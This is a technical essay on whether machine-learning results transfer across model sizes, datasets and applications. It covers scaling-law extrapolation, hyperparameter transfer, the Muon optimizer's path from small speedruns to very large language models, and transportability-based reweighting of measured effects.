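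Lourie and colleagues explain the change by picturing the loss around the best settings as a bowl that is steep in a few directions and almost flat in the others. The number of steep directions, γ (gamma), is the effective number of hyperparameters, and it fell to one in their larger models. If seed noise is negligible, the expected gap between the best of M random tries and the true best shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). A search that takes 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and about 860 with three.

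Large searches take little compute when the models are small. If text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. The 256 configurations that made the law accurate would together use 0.4% of that run's compute if trained at 4 million parameters.

### Carrying hyperparameters to a larger model

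The best learning rate usually changes with model size, so a team that has tuned a small model still needs settings for the large one. One approach is to fit a rule for how the best values change with size. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used such a rule in reverse, going from a large model to smaller ones. They started with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the rule gave peak rates of 0.00052 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.00097 for one with 190 million.

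Another approach is to change the training recipe so that the best setting stays the same at every model size. The best-known example is the *maximal update parametrization* (muP). *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes it as a way of setting up models that guarantees their outputs converge as the models grow.

Adam, for example, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Each number in a layer is a sum of the previous layer's numbers, each multiplied by a parameter. Suppose the layer is 256 numbers wide, each number is about 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. If all the parameters move in the direction that raises the sum, one step changes it by 0.256. In a layer 1,024 wide, the same step changes it by 1.024, which may overshoot. When the width grows fourfold, muP divides the learning rate for these inner layers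 by four, which brings the change back to 0.256. It also rescales the output layer and the starting values. The team can then search for a learning rate on the narrow model and use the same nominal value on the wide one.

Later researchers have extended such rules to depth, batch size and training length. Lourie and colleagues observe that many methods of transferring hyperparameters from small models to larger ones work reasonably well, and suggest that this is because larger models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters. They had only mixed success predicting the loss of any given configuration at a larger size, and found it hard to beat a formula that ignored how the best hyperparameters change with size.

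These rules help a team choose suitable settings for the method and the baseline at full size, but they don't predict which will perform better. A rule derived for Adam may be wrong for a new optimizer whose steps have a different size from Adam's.

### Errors grow with distance

A law can fit its data well and still predict poorly far outside their range. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near those sizes but diverged farther away. For a very large model, the first term of the formula makes up nearly all of the predicted value, so the prediction depends mostly on the estimate of e, which varied widely between fits.

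The growth of the error is easiest to calculate when e is known. The law then becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, and each prediction is a weighted sum of the measured values. With four equally spaced sizes, the weights from smallest to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for a prediction one step beyond the largest. An error at the largest size therefore passes into the prediction in full. For a prediction five steps beyond, the largest size has a weight of 2.2 and the smallest a weight of −1.7. If the sizes double from 4 to 34 million parameters, five more steps reach only about 1.1 billion.

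Lourie and colleagues derive a plan for dividing compute among model sizes, but they have not yet tested it. The plan has many runs at the smallest size, where each run takes little compute and tuning is hard. The few runs at the largest size still use most of the budget. A few widely spaced sizes should also be more informative than many close together.

### Where should the normalization layers go?

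Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to place a transformer's *normalization layers*, which rescale the numbers passing through it. The field took nearly three years to settle this question. The original 2017 design placed them after each block's output is added back to its input (*post-norm*), which made training delicate. In 2018 researchers moved them to the start of the block (*pre-norm*). A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plentiful data. In 2020 a theoretical analysis settled the question by showing that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

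The researchers trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, which took about as much compute as five runs at a billion. They then made four checks:

| Check | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the search close to the best settings? If so, the lowest losses should follow the pattern that the bowl predicts. | Yes | Yes, but over a smaller range of losses |
| Will larger models be easier to tune? A growing share of configurations should come close to the best loss. | Yes, clearly | Only slightly, and many runs still cluster at a worse loss |
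| Does loss still track ability? Models with equal loss should score alike on tasks that small models can partly do. | Yes | Yes, with the same trend as pre-norm |
| Does the scaling law appear? A fit to the two smaller sizes should predict the third. | Very well | Reasonably well |

Each check tests an assumption, and a failed check suggests what to fix. If the first or fourth check fails, for example, the cause is probably poor tuning or a bug in the code.

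When they combined all the sizes, pre-norm scaled better over the range they had tested. Beyond that range, which design was better depended on how they extrapolated. If each design had its own irreducible error, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm. If both shared one irreducible error, pre-norm stayed ahead and its advantage grew. Both versions predicted the held-out size about equally well, so they couldn't tell from the measurements which was right.

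Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at scales close to those they measured, where the law is most reliable. Their choice matches current practice. It also has some independent support, since HybridNorm, which uses post-norm in half of each layer, broke down at 3 billion parameters.

The case is still a weak test of the approach, because the researchers knew the accepted answer when they decided how to weigh conflicting evidence. The comparison may also have favoured pre-norm at the largest size, 134 million parameters. Post-norm is harder to tune, and it had about four times as many configurations as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes, but at the largest size both had 128. A more convincing test would be to predict the result for a new method before anyone had trained it at scale.

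### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Lourie and colleagues connect loss to ability through a strong assumption, based on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They assume that models with equal loss have about the same abilities if the pretraining data stay fixed, even if the models differ in size, hyperparameters or architecture. Under this assumption, a method with a better loss curve reaches any given level of ability with less compute, even for abilities that nobody can forecast.

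Zhao and colleagues also kept the data fixed, but their results contradict this assumption:

| Model with 1.2 billion parameters | Validation loss | Loss above baseline | Average accuracy on 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 2.3% | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 3.0% | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 13.2% | 42.2% |

Sigmoid Attention, the worst change in the audit, and SSMax both alter the formula for a transformer's attention weights, while AttnRes changes how layers combine the outputs of earlier layers. SSMax and AttnRes have almost the same accuracy, although AttnRes has a much higher loss. If accuracy had fallen by as much per unit of added loss as it did for AttnRes, it would have fallen by about 1 point for Sigmoid Attention and about 1.4 points for SSMax. The actual drops were 16 and 6 points.

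The average scores look solid. Sigmoid Attention lost 18 points when the researchers trained it at 3 billion parameters. The task-by-task explanation looks less solid. Zhao and colleagues report that Sigmoid Attention's accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks. Those falls would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. The figures for SSMax don't add up either.

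The type of change may explain this. All the models that Lourie and colleagues trained use softmax, the standard formula for attention weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Sigmoid Attention spreads its weights too thinly to pick out one particular earlier word. Such a fault would barely show in the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in 100 depended on finding an exact earlier word, and the loss on those tokens rose by 5.8, the average would rise by 0.058, which is the whole gap between Sigmoid Attention and the baseline.

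The choice of tasks explains at most part of the conflict. Lourie and colleagues used six multiple-choice tasks, not including LAMBADA. However, all six were among the 12 that Zhao and colleagues used, and Sigmoid Attention did worse on those six too.

Text length is another possible explanation. The formulas for Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both include the number of tokens in the sequence. The researchers measured validation loss on sequences of 1,024 tokens, but many test questions are much shorter, so the two methods may have behaved differently on the tasks than in training. Measuring the loss on short texts would test this.

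Poor tuning is a less satisfying explanation. The shared settings may well have held back the methods that failed, but the assumption is supposed to hold across hyperparameters, so even a badly tuned model should have the ability its loss implies.

The assumption is therefore a reasonable default for changes in size, shape and training settings, but not for changes to the attention weights. The third check by Lourie and colleagues, which compares loss with accuracy on a few tasks, would probably have caught the problem with Sigmoid Attention. It takes little compute, so anyone who uses loss to choose an architecture should include it. Loss can also be too imprecise to identify small gains. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on different hardware, its loss changed by 0.015, which is twice the loss advantage of Softpick, their most accurate method at that size.

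### Many tasks do not improve smoothly

Even with an ordinary architecture, accuracy on a particular task can be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as the pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, accuracy got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or had no trend.

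The pattern for one task can also change between studies. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks and may differ elsewhere. Even so, a team needs evidence that a task scales predictably before it relies on a forecast.

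Bhagia and colleagues made such forecasts for individual tasks. They trained 16 small models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 1 to 10 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. For each task they fitted the scaling law to the loss on the correct answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. They used both curves to predict the accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% as much compute as training the two large ones.

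The predictions were within about 2 points for four tasks and off by 6.9 points on average for the other four. The errors were largest on two sets of school science questions. On the harder set, the 7-billion-parameter model was predicted to score 51.5% but scored 61.9%. Two more tasks, including BoolQ, had been left out because accuracy did not rise steadily among the small models, so the eight tasks tested were already the ones with steadier trends.

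Much of the error was the same for both large models. For the harder science questions, the predictions were too low by 10.4 and 11.1 points, so the predicted difference between the models was wrong by less than one point. On seven of the eight tasks, the predictions correctly put the larger model ahead. A team that only needs to know which of two models is better can therefore use a less accurate forecast. But two methods may not share their errors as closely as two sizes of the same model do.

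### Changing the training data

When the training data changes, a team can no longer assume that loss predicts ability, because models trained on different texts can have the same loss but different abilities. The team also has to choose which text to measure the loss on, and that choice can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering task, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

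Small models can still be good guides to the effects of large differences in training data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of several sizes on ten sources or selections of text, including scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. They checked how well the loss of a 57-million-parameter model predicted the loss of a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute. On four of six test sets, the small model's loss explained at least 97% of the variation in the large model's loss between sources. It explained 89% on the Pile, a large mixed collection, and 65% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Models with 40 million parameters were also poor guides on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

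The small models were useful even on tasks where their accuracy was no better than guessing, because their loss still showed which data had brought them closer to the right answers. A team comparing data recipes on a very small model should therefore record the loss on each task as well as the accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training text for the large one. The selected text was better than randomly chosen text at every proxy size they tried, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

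These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who found that a small and a large model ranked 23 data recipes very differently. The results probably differ because the 23 recipes were more alike. Books and Wikipedia are very different sources, whereas many of the recipes were variants of one collection, for example with stricter removal of duplicates. Tuning the large model separately for each recipe may also have changed the order.

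Their remedy is to train the small models with a much lower learning rate than usual. For a single training step with learning rate η (eta), the change in validation loss is approximately

change = −η × a + η² × q/2

where a measures how well the training text points the model towards the validation text, and q measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose recipe X has a = 1.0 and q = 8, and recipe Y has a = 0.9 and q = 4. With η = 0.01, X lowers the loss by 0.0096 and Y by 0.0088, so X wins. With η = 0.1, X lowers it by 0.06 and Y by 0.07, so Y wins. At a low enough learning rate, only a matters, and the order of the recipes by a tends to stay the same as models grow.

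Lowering the small models' learning rate worked well in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which took more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, three kinds of small model produced rankings of the recipes that had a correlation below 0.75 with the tuned large model's ranking. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three. Wang and colleagues recommend a rate 10 to 100 times lower than the standard one. They also prove, for a simplified type of network, that a wide enough model with a low enough learning rate ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one.

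Fully tuning the small model for every recipe would take 5,888 runs for 23 recipes with 256 configurations each. Using a lower learning rate avoids this, but the ranking then mainly reflects how similar each recipe is to the validation text. If a team wants a model that writes code but measures loss on web pages, a low learning rate will give it a stable ranking of how well the recipes suit web pages, not code. The largest models in these experiments had about a billion parameters and saw each text only once, so the lower learning rate remains untested for much larger models and for training that repeats its data.

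## The Muon optimizer, followed from a small image task to large language models

Muon is one of the few recent methods with a public record at every step from a tiny experiment to some of the largest language models. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed the optimizer in 2024, partly by trying to train a small image classifier in a few seconds. Within about a year, Moonshot AI had used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The evidence at each stage justified some conclusions but not others.

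### What Muon does

Most of a network's parameters are in matrices, and each training step adds an update matrix to each of them. An update's *singular values* measure how strongly it acts in different directions. In transformers, a few directions usually dominate the updates that Adam produces. Muon averages recent gradients and replaces the result with a nearby *orthogonal* matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, so each step changes every direction by about the same amount. Jordan guesses that the weaker directions matter for learning even though their gradients are small.

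Finding the exact orthogonal matrix is slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides the averaged gradient by its overall size and then applies this formula five times:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The formula changes each singular value x separately. Suppose a matrix has two singular values, 10 and 1. Dividing them by the overall size, √(10² + 1²), gives 0.995 and 0.0995, and applying the formula five times brings them to 0.70 and 0.71. They don't reach 1, but they are almost equal. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, reports that the remaining variation hardly matters. Muon trains only the matrices in hidden layers, and AdamW usually trains the other parameters, including the embedding table and the output layer.

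### A record on small photographs

An early result for Muon came from a contest to train a classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the least time. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, Muon cut the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on one Nvidia A100, a 21% reduction.

This result supported a claim about one small image classifier but provided little evidence about language models. Jordan explains that many of Muon's details, including the order of its operations and the coefficients in its formula, came from trial and error on CIFAR-10, so part of the gain might have been specific to that task.

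One reason to expect Muon to work beyond the small image task was that Jordan inspected transformer updates and found the imbalance between directions that Muon corrects. This is a simple form of Steel's process tracing, because it checks one stage of the mechanism in a different kind of model.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The *NanoGPT speedrun* began as a contest to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Prime Intellect's agents entered a version that counts steps instead of time. The target matches the loss of Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at 124 million parameters. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. They must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss meets the target.

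Karpathy's code took 45 minutes. In June 2024 Jordan cut the time to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model encodes the positions of tokens. Muon cut it to 24.9 minutes in October, and an improved version of Muon took 22.3 minutes a week later. Jordan puts Muon's speedup at 1.35 times. Based on the contest's table of records, the first Muon entry was 1.26 times as fast as the tuned code, and the second was 1.41 times as fast. The first entry was 1.8 times as fast as Karpathy's original code, so using that code as the baseline would have greatly overstated Muon's gain.

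Jordan then reported that the gain continued at 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched the biggest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages, in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan also reports a larger gap in cost, $233 against $576 for Karpathy's model of the same size, but that compares two entire training recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

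Researchers could estimate the extra arithmetic at full scale without training anything. As a share of a training step, it is at most about

T × m / B

where T is the number of rounds of the formula, m the width of the model and B the number of tokens per step. For the speedrun this is 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7%. For Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, it is 5 × 16,384 / 16,000,000, or 0.5%.

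At the end of 2024, the evidence suggested that Muon trained small language models about a third faster than a reasonably tuned AdamW, with no sign of the gain shrinking in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Jordan wrote that it was still unknown whether Muon would work with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, whether its extra computation could be shared across a large cluster, and whether Muon would help with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

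### Two changes for larger training runs

Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI (2025) answered the first two questions in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that Muon's gains shrank as they trained larger models on more text, and they made two changes.

The first change was to add weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. Without it, some parameters and layer outputs kept growing until they were too large for the chips' number format to represent precisely. Liu and colleagues showed the effect of weight decay on a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon was ahead early on, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW.

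That model is smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter one Jordan had tested, so size alone can't explain why the problem appeared. The new test was also much longer, at 125 tokens per parameter, compared with about 6 for speedrun entries by January 2025. Srivastava (2025), in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT*, reports that weight decay hurt more than it helped in the contest, because it usually gives up some early progress for later stability. Contestants therefore had reason to leave out a component that large models need.

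The second change concerned the size of the updates. An orthogonal matrix with A rows and B columns has min(A, B) singular values, all equal to 1. The squares of its entries add up to min(A, B), and it has A × B entries, so a typical entry is

√(1 / max(A, B))

A typical entry in Muon's update is 0.031 for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and 0.0078 for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix. With the same learning rate, the parameters of the larger matrix move only a quarter as far. Liu and colleagues multiply each update to an A by B matrix by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes a typical entry 0.2 in every matrix, close to the size of AdamW's updates. They could then use Muon with the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

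With both changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the compute in their scaling-law experiments. They then trained Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters (about 3 billion active for any one token), on 5.7 trillion tokens. By February 2025, the evidence was that the original Muon had not transferred fully but a repaired version had. Someone who saw the speedrun's version fall behind on a long run could have wrongly rejected Muon altogether.

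### Adoption, and comparisons with tuned rivals

Larger models have since used Muon. Srivastava lists Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, another Chinese model, and *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) adds Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's scaling of the updates.

These models show that Muon can train very large systems, but measuring its gain over AdamW would require a second run of the same size using AdamW. Estimates of the gain therefore have to come from smaller controlled comparisons, whose results disagree.

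Liu and colleagues' figure amounts to a nearly twofold speedup. Wen and colleagues, who tuned each optimizer separately, measured a speedup of about 1.1 times on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The studies used different models, text and tuning, so no single cause clearly explains the difference. The amount of training text also affects which optimizer is fastest. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an earlier report on Wen and colleagues' study, describes Muon as the fastest at the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. At 8 times that ratio, SOAP, another optimizer that uses matrices, overtook it. At 16 times, on a model with 130 million parameters, a small variation on AdamW also beat Muon.

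Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* gave the two optimizers equal time on a 4.7-billion-parameter model. A Muon step took about 16% longer in Lingle's code, so Muon got 43,000 steps and AdamW 50,000. Jordan's estimate of the overhead was 0.7%, but it counts only arithmetic. Muon's best loss was 2.237 and AdamW's 2.243. This gap of 0.006 is small, and each figure is the best of five learning rates, though Lingle calls the margin respectable. Zhao and colleagues saw their baseline's loss change by 0.015 when they changed only the hardware.

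Muon's advantage has carried over to some other uses but not all. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that Muon only matched AdamW when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a public model. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) tested it on a state-space model, which reads text with a running memory instead of attention. Muon reached AdamW's final loss with 58% as much training text. But it did best when it trained only one of two groups of matrices, so researchers had to test again where to apply it.

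### Are contests better evidence than papers?

Jordan has argued that contests such as the speedrun are better evidence than papers. Many papers have claimed to beat AdamW, often by large margins, yet developers who spend billions on training have adopted almost none of the new optimizers. Jordan concludes that the research is at fault, mainly because researchers don't tune AdamW enough.

A popular contest reduces the risk of a poorly tuned baseline in two ways. The baseline is the previous record, which many people have already tried to improve, and competitors can correct each other's mistakes. Muon takes longer per step than AdamW, so if some setting let AdamW learn as much from each token, anyone could set a record by replacing Muon with AdamW. In the first months, seven researchers set 12 further records, all using Muon. A reader only has to trust that some rival knew how to tune AdamW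 and wanted the record, rather than trust Jordan's own tuning.

The problem Jordan describes now affects work on Muon itself. *Tune the Baseline First* examined a published refinement that changes the strength of Muon's weight decay during training. Tuning ordinary Muon equally well removed about 90% of the refinement's advantage at the smallest model size. The share that remained rose from 10% to 13% and then 21% as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. The refinement may therefore matter more in larger models than the smallest test suggested.

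The argument for contests also weakens over time. Each new record comes with further adjustments that suit the rest of the recipe to Muon, so anyone who wants to bring AdamW back must retune more and more of it. This makes the lack of a new AdamW record weaker evidence that Muon is better.

Contestants can also overfit to the speedrun. Jordan agrees that some speedrun methods are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the model's output scores. The runs have also become steadily less like real training. Wang (2026) reports a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, down from 45 minutes two years earlier.

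Stricter statistics don't solve this. The step-count version requires

(3.28 − average loss) × √n ≥ 0.004

for n seeds, so one run must reach 3.276, while four must average 3.278. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) puts the variation between seeds at about 0.0013, so a recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 passes about once in 1,000 attempts. The rule protects against lucky seeds but not against a recipe that suits only this model and this text.

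Other optimizers have also gained on Muon in the step-count contest. A *Leaderboard* (2026) lists two starting entries from April, both by Jordan, in which Muon needed 3,500 steps and AdamW needed 5,625, or 1.61 times as many. By June, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), researchers had improved both with Hyperball, a technique they compared with ordinary weight decay. Muon then needed 3,325 steps and Adam 4,875, or 1.47 times as many. A version of SOAP with Hyperball needed only 3,125. Better regularisation could therefore remove part of AdamW's original deficit, but most of it remained, and Muon was no longer the fastest.

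This is the self-correction that Jordan predicted, though people other than Muon's inventor carried it out. Winning a contest is good evidence that a method beats serious rivals under the contest's conditions, but Liu and colleagues needed long training runs to find out whether Muon also wins under other conditions.

### Two refinements that stop adding up

*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 optimizers on language models of up to a billion parameters and on image classifiers, and tested which of Muon's components produce its gain. On a 350-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a perplexity of 17.78. Removing the part of AdamW that rescales each parameter's step raised perplexity to 70.74. Adding Muon's orthogonalisation then lowered it to 16.86, and two smaller components lowered it further to 16.60. Orthogonalisation therefore accounts for most of Muon's advantage over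 AdamW in this setting.

The order of the operations matters as much. When Li and colleagues averaged the updates after orthogonalising them instead of before, perplexity was 23.01. Tuddenham and colleagues published an optimizer that used this order in 2022, and a well-tuned older method beat it. That result was evidence against their version, but Muon's later success showed that it didn't rule out orthogonalisation in general.

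Li and colleagues then tested two refinements, separately and together. One scales each update according to the shape of its matrix. The other applies Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest gradient extra weight, after the orthogonalisation instead of before it. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | Standard Muon | Shape adjustment | Later Nesterov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
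| Standard transformer, 350 million | 16.60 | 16.52 | 16.57 | 16.51 |
| Standard transformer, 1 billion | 13.72 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.58 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340 million | 24.26 | 24.02 | 24.12 | 24.12 |

At a billion parameters, each refinement lowers perplexity by 0.08, and the two together lower it by 0.14, close to the sum. In Gated DeltaNet, which uses a form of attention that takes less computation on long texts, the refinements lower perplexity by 0.24 and 0.14 separately but by only 0.14 together, so the model does worse with both than with the first alone.

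These differences are small. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so improving it from 16.52 to 16.51 lowers the loss by 0.0006, less than half the variation between seeds in the speedrun. The loss changes by about 0.004 in the other two rows, roughly three times that variation, but the table gives one figure per configuration and no measure of spread.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, but the Gated DeltaNet runs also used different text and longer sequences (32,000 tokens instead of 256), either of which could be the cause. Running the refinements on a standard transformer with the same text and sequence length would test whether the architecture is responsible.

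Sequence length seems to matter for Muon as a whole. On a standard transformer with the same source of text, Muon beat AdamW at 256 tokens (perplexity 13.72 against 14.48) but lost at 32,000 (22.54 against 21.87). Li and colleagues caution that the amount of training may have differed between the two lengths.

In their tests on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a small transformer scored 77.38% with Muon and 72.15% with AdamW. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 75.25% with Muon and 75.56% with AdamW. Muon beat AdamW only on the transformer, even though it had set its first record with a small convolutional network on very similar photographs.

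### What one success cannot show

Muon shows that a method that began on CIFAR-10 and a 124-million-parameter model can become useful at a trillion parameters. It doesn't show how often this happens. People study Muon closely because it succeeded, and its history would look the same whether 2 or 15 of every 20 record-setting changes transferred.

The speedrun's public history would allow a proper count of how many changes transfer. Researchers could list every change that set a record before a fixed date, retune each one for a larger model and a longer run, and compare it with an equally tuned baseline. They would have to include changes that nobody adopted and treat repairs consistently. If Muon with weight decay still counts as Muon, they should also try to repair other methods before recording them as failures.

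## Judging transfer from one application to another

Muon beat AdamW on a small transformer trained on CIFAR-100 but did slightly worse on a convolutional network trained on the same images. A method's advantage can therefore disappear even when the scale stays the same. Anyone who wants to take a method that worked on one dataset and use it on another of similar size faces the same problem.

To judge whether a result will transfer, a researcher lists the differences between the two applications and works out which ones would change the method's effect. Many differences would not change it. For example, if the target application has different categories, that affects both the method and the baseline, so the gap between them may stay the same.

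### Listing what differs

Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, divides a machine-learning application into three parts: the problem definition, including the population it covers and the measure of success; the data, a particular dataset that someone sampled, measured and usually labelled; and the algorithm, with its hyperparameters and training procedure. Woods observes that researchers often merge the problem and the data, so that "automated essay scoring" means doing well on a few small collections of essays.

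Suppose a team classifies documents by picking out the passages that look most relevant and giving only those to a model. The team tested this method on company reports and wants to use it on customer emails.

| What differs | Company reports (proxy) | Customer emails (target) | Would it change the method's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 | 8 | Probably not |
| Measure of success | Accuracy | Share of urgent emails caught | Possibly, if the gain comes from other categories |
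| Document length | 80% long | 20% long | Yes, because a short document has little to discard |
| Labels | Trained staff | Customers' own choices from a menu | Random errors would shrink the measured gain but not reverse it |

The team can fill in the last column only because it knows how the method works. The method removes irrelevant text, so the differences that matter most are those that affect the amount of irrelevant text. Without some idea of the mechanism, the team could not rule out any difference as a possible reason for failure.

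Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) remark in *External Validity* that researchers readily list threats to a result's generality but rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying it elsewhere, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. They use their theory of *transportability* to derive which conclusions follow from those assumptions.

### Reweighting the measured effects

In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure how well a treatment works in each age group. They want to know how well it would work in New York City, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities, then

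P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where the sum runs over the age groups z. Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. The trial supplies the effect at each age and New York's population figures supply the weights, so nobody has to run a trial in New York.

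To compare a method with a baseline, a researcher applies the formula to both and subtracts:

effect in the target = Σ (effect in group z) × (share of group z in the target)

Suppose the passage-picking method gains 2 points of accuracy on long documents and loses 1 point on short ones, where it sometimes discards something important.

| | Share of long documents | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
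| Company reports | 80% | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 | +1.4 |
| Customer emails | 20% | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.4 |

The method helps on the proxy and hurts in the target, even though it has the same effect on a document of a given length in both. Its average effect is zero when a third of the documents are long. Readers could not calculate this from the average of +1.4 alone, so it is worth reporting the effect separately for each group that might matter.

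The reweighted estimate is usually less precise than the original one. Suppose the proxy's test set has 1,000 documents, and on 9% of them exactly one of the two systems is right. The standard error of the measured gain is then about 0.95 points. Only 200 of the documents are short, and the prediction for emails depends mostly on those. The prediction's standard error is about 1.7 points, so with an estimate of −0.4 the true effect could still be a gain. Testing 800 short documents and 200 long ones would reduce the standard error to 0.95 points. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take more than 20,000 documents in the target's proportions.

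### Assumptions behind the formula

The calculation is valid only under these conditions:

- The method's effect within each group is the same in the proxy and the target.
- Every group in the target also appears in the proxy. If some emails contain hundreds of pages of attachments, the team has no measured effect to apply to them.
- The method does not change which group an example belongs to. Sorting examples by the length of the model's answer would break this condition if the method makes answers longer. The weights would then have to be the shares that occur in the target once the method is in use.

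The first condition can fail when the grouping variable is only a marker for the real cause. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language skill, which is related to age but doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If the cities differ in age, the result needs adjusting. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from data on skill alone, so they have to know why the populations differ.

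The same can happen with documents. Suppose the method actually gains 3 points on documents that cover several topics and loses 1 point on all others. Three quarters of the long company reports cover several topics, and no short ones do. The measured effects are then the same as in the example, +2 on long documents and −1 on short ones. But if only a quarter of the long emails cover several topics, the method has no net effect on them, and the overall effect is −0.8, twice the predicted loss.

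Nobody can tell from the company reports alone whether a gain will transfer to another application. A team moving to a task of similar scale can often run a small test on the target task, which is much harder when the target is a vastly larger model. A result far from the reweighted prediction suggests that the list of differences between the applications is incomplete or that the original gain had a different cause.

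In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023), Elangovan, He and colleagues describe training a language model to find statements in biomedical abstracts that one protein modifies another in a particular way. On the test set, 62.5% of the statements it reported were correct. Experts then checked 30 of its confident predictions on new abstracts, and only 6 were correct. At the test-set rate, about 19 would have been correct, so a sample of 30 was enough to show that the rate had not carried over to the new abstracts.

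Elangovan and colleagues suspected that the model had learned superficial patterns, such as how close the protein names were to a particular word, though the usual explanation would be that the new abstracts came from a different distribution. They built a simple decision tree from such patterns. On the test set, the tree agreed more with the model's predictions than with the correct labels, scoring 0.73 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The training and test abstracts came from a random split of one dataset, so they shared these patterns, and the test could not expose the weakness. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove the model relied on the patterns, but it shows why they advise checking internal validity before blaming a difference between datasets.

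### How many tasks are enough?

Reweighting provides evidence about only one target. Many papers make a broader claim, for instance that a method helps with document classification in general, which requires evidence from several tasks.

An estimate of how well a result transfers depends on which factors the researchers hold fixed and which they sample. For a *fixed factor*, the claim covers only the values tested. For a *random factor*, the tested values stand for a larger population. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) gives the example of three language models that have to find a checkmate in one move. The number of solved examples in the prompt is fixed, so the result covers only prompts with that many examples. The chess position is random, because the claim is about positions in general.

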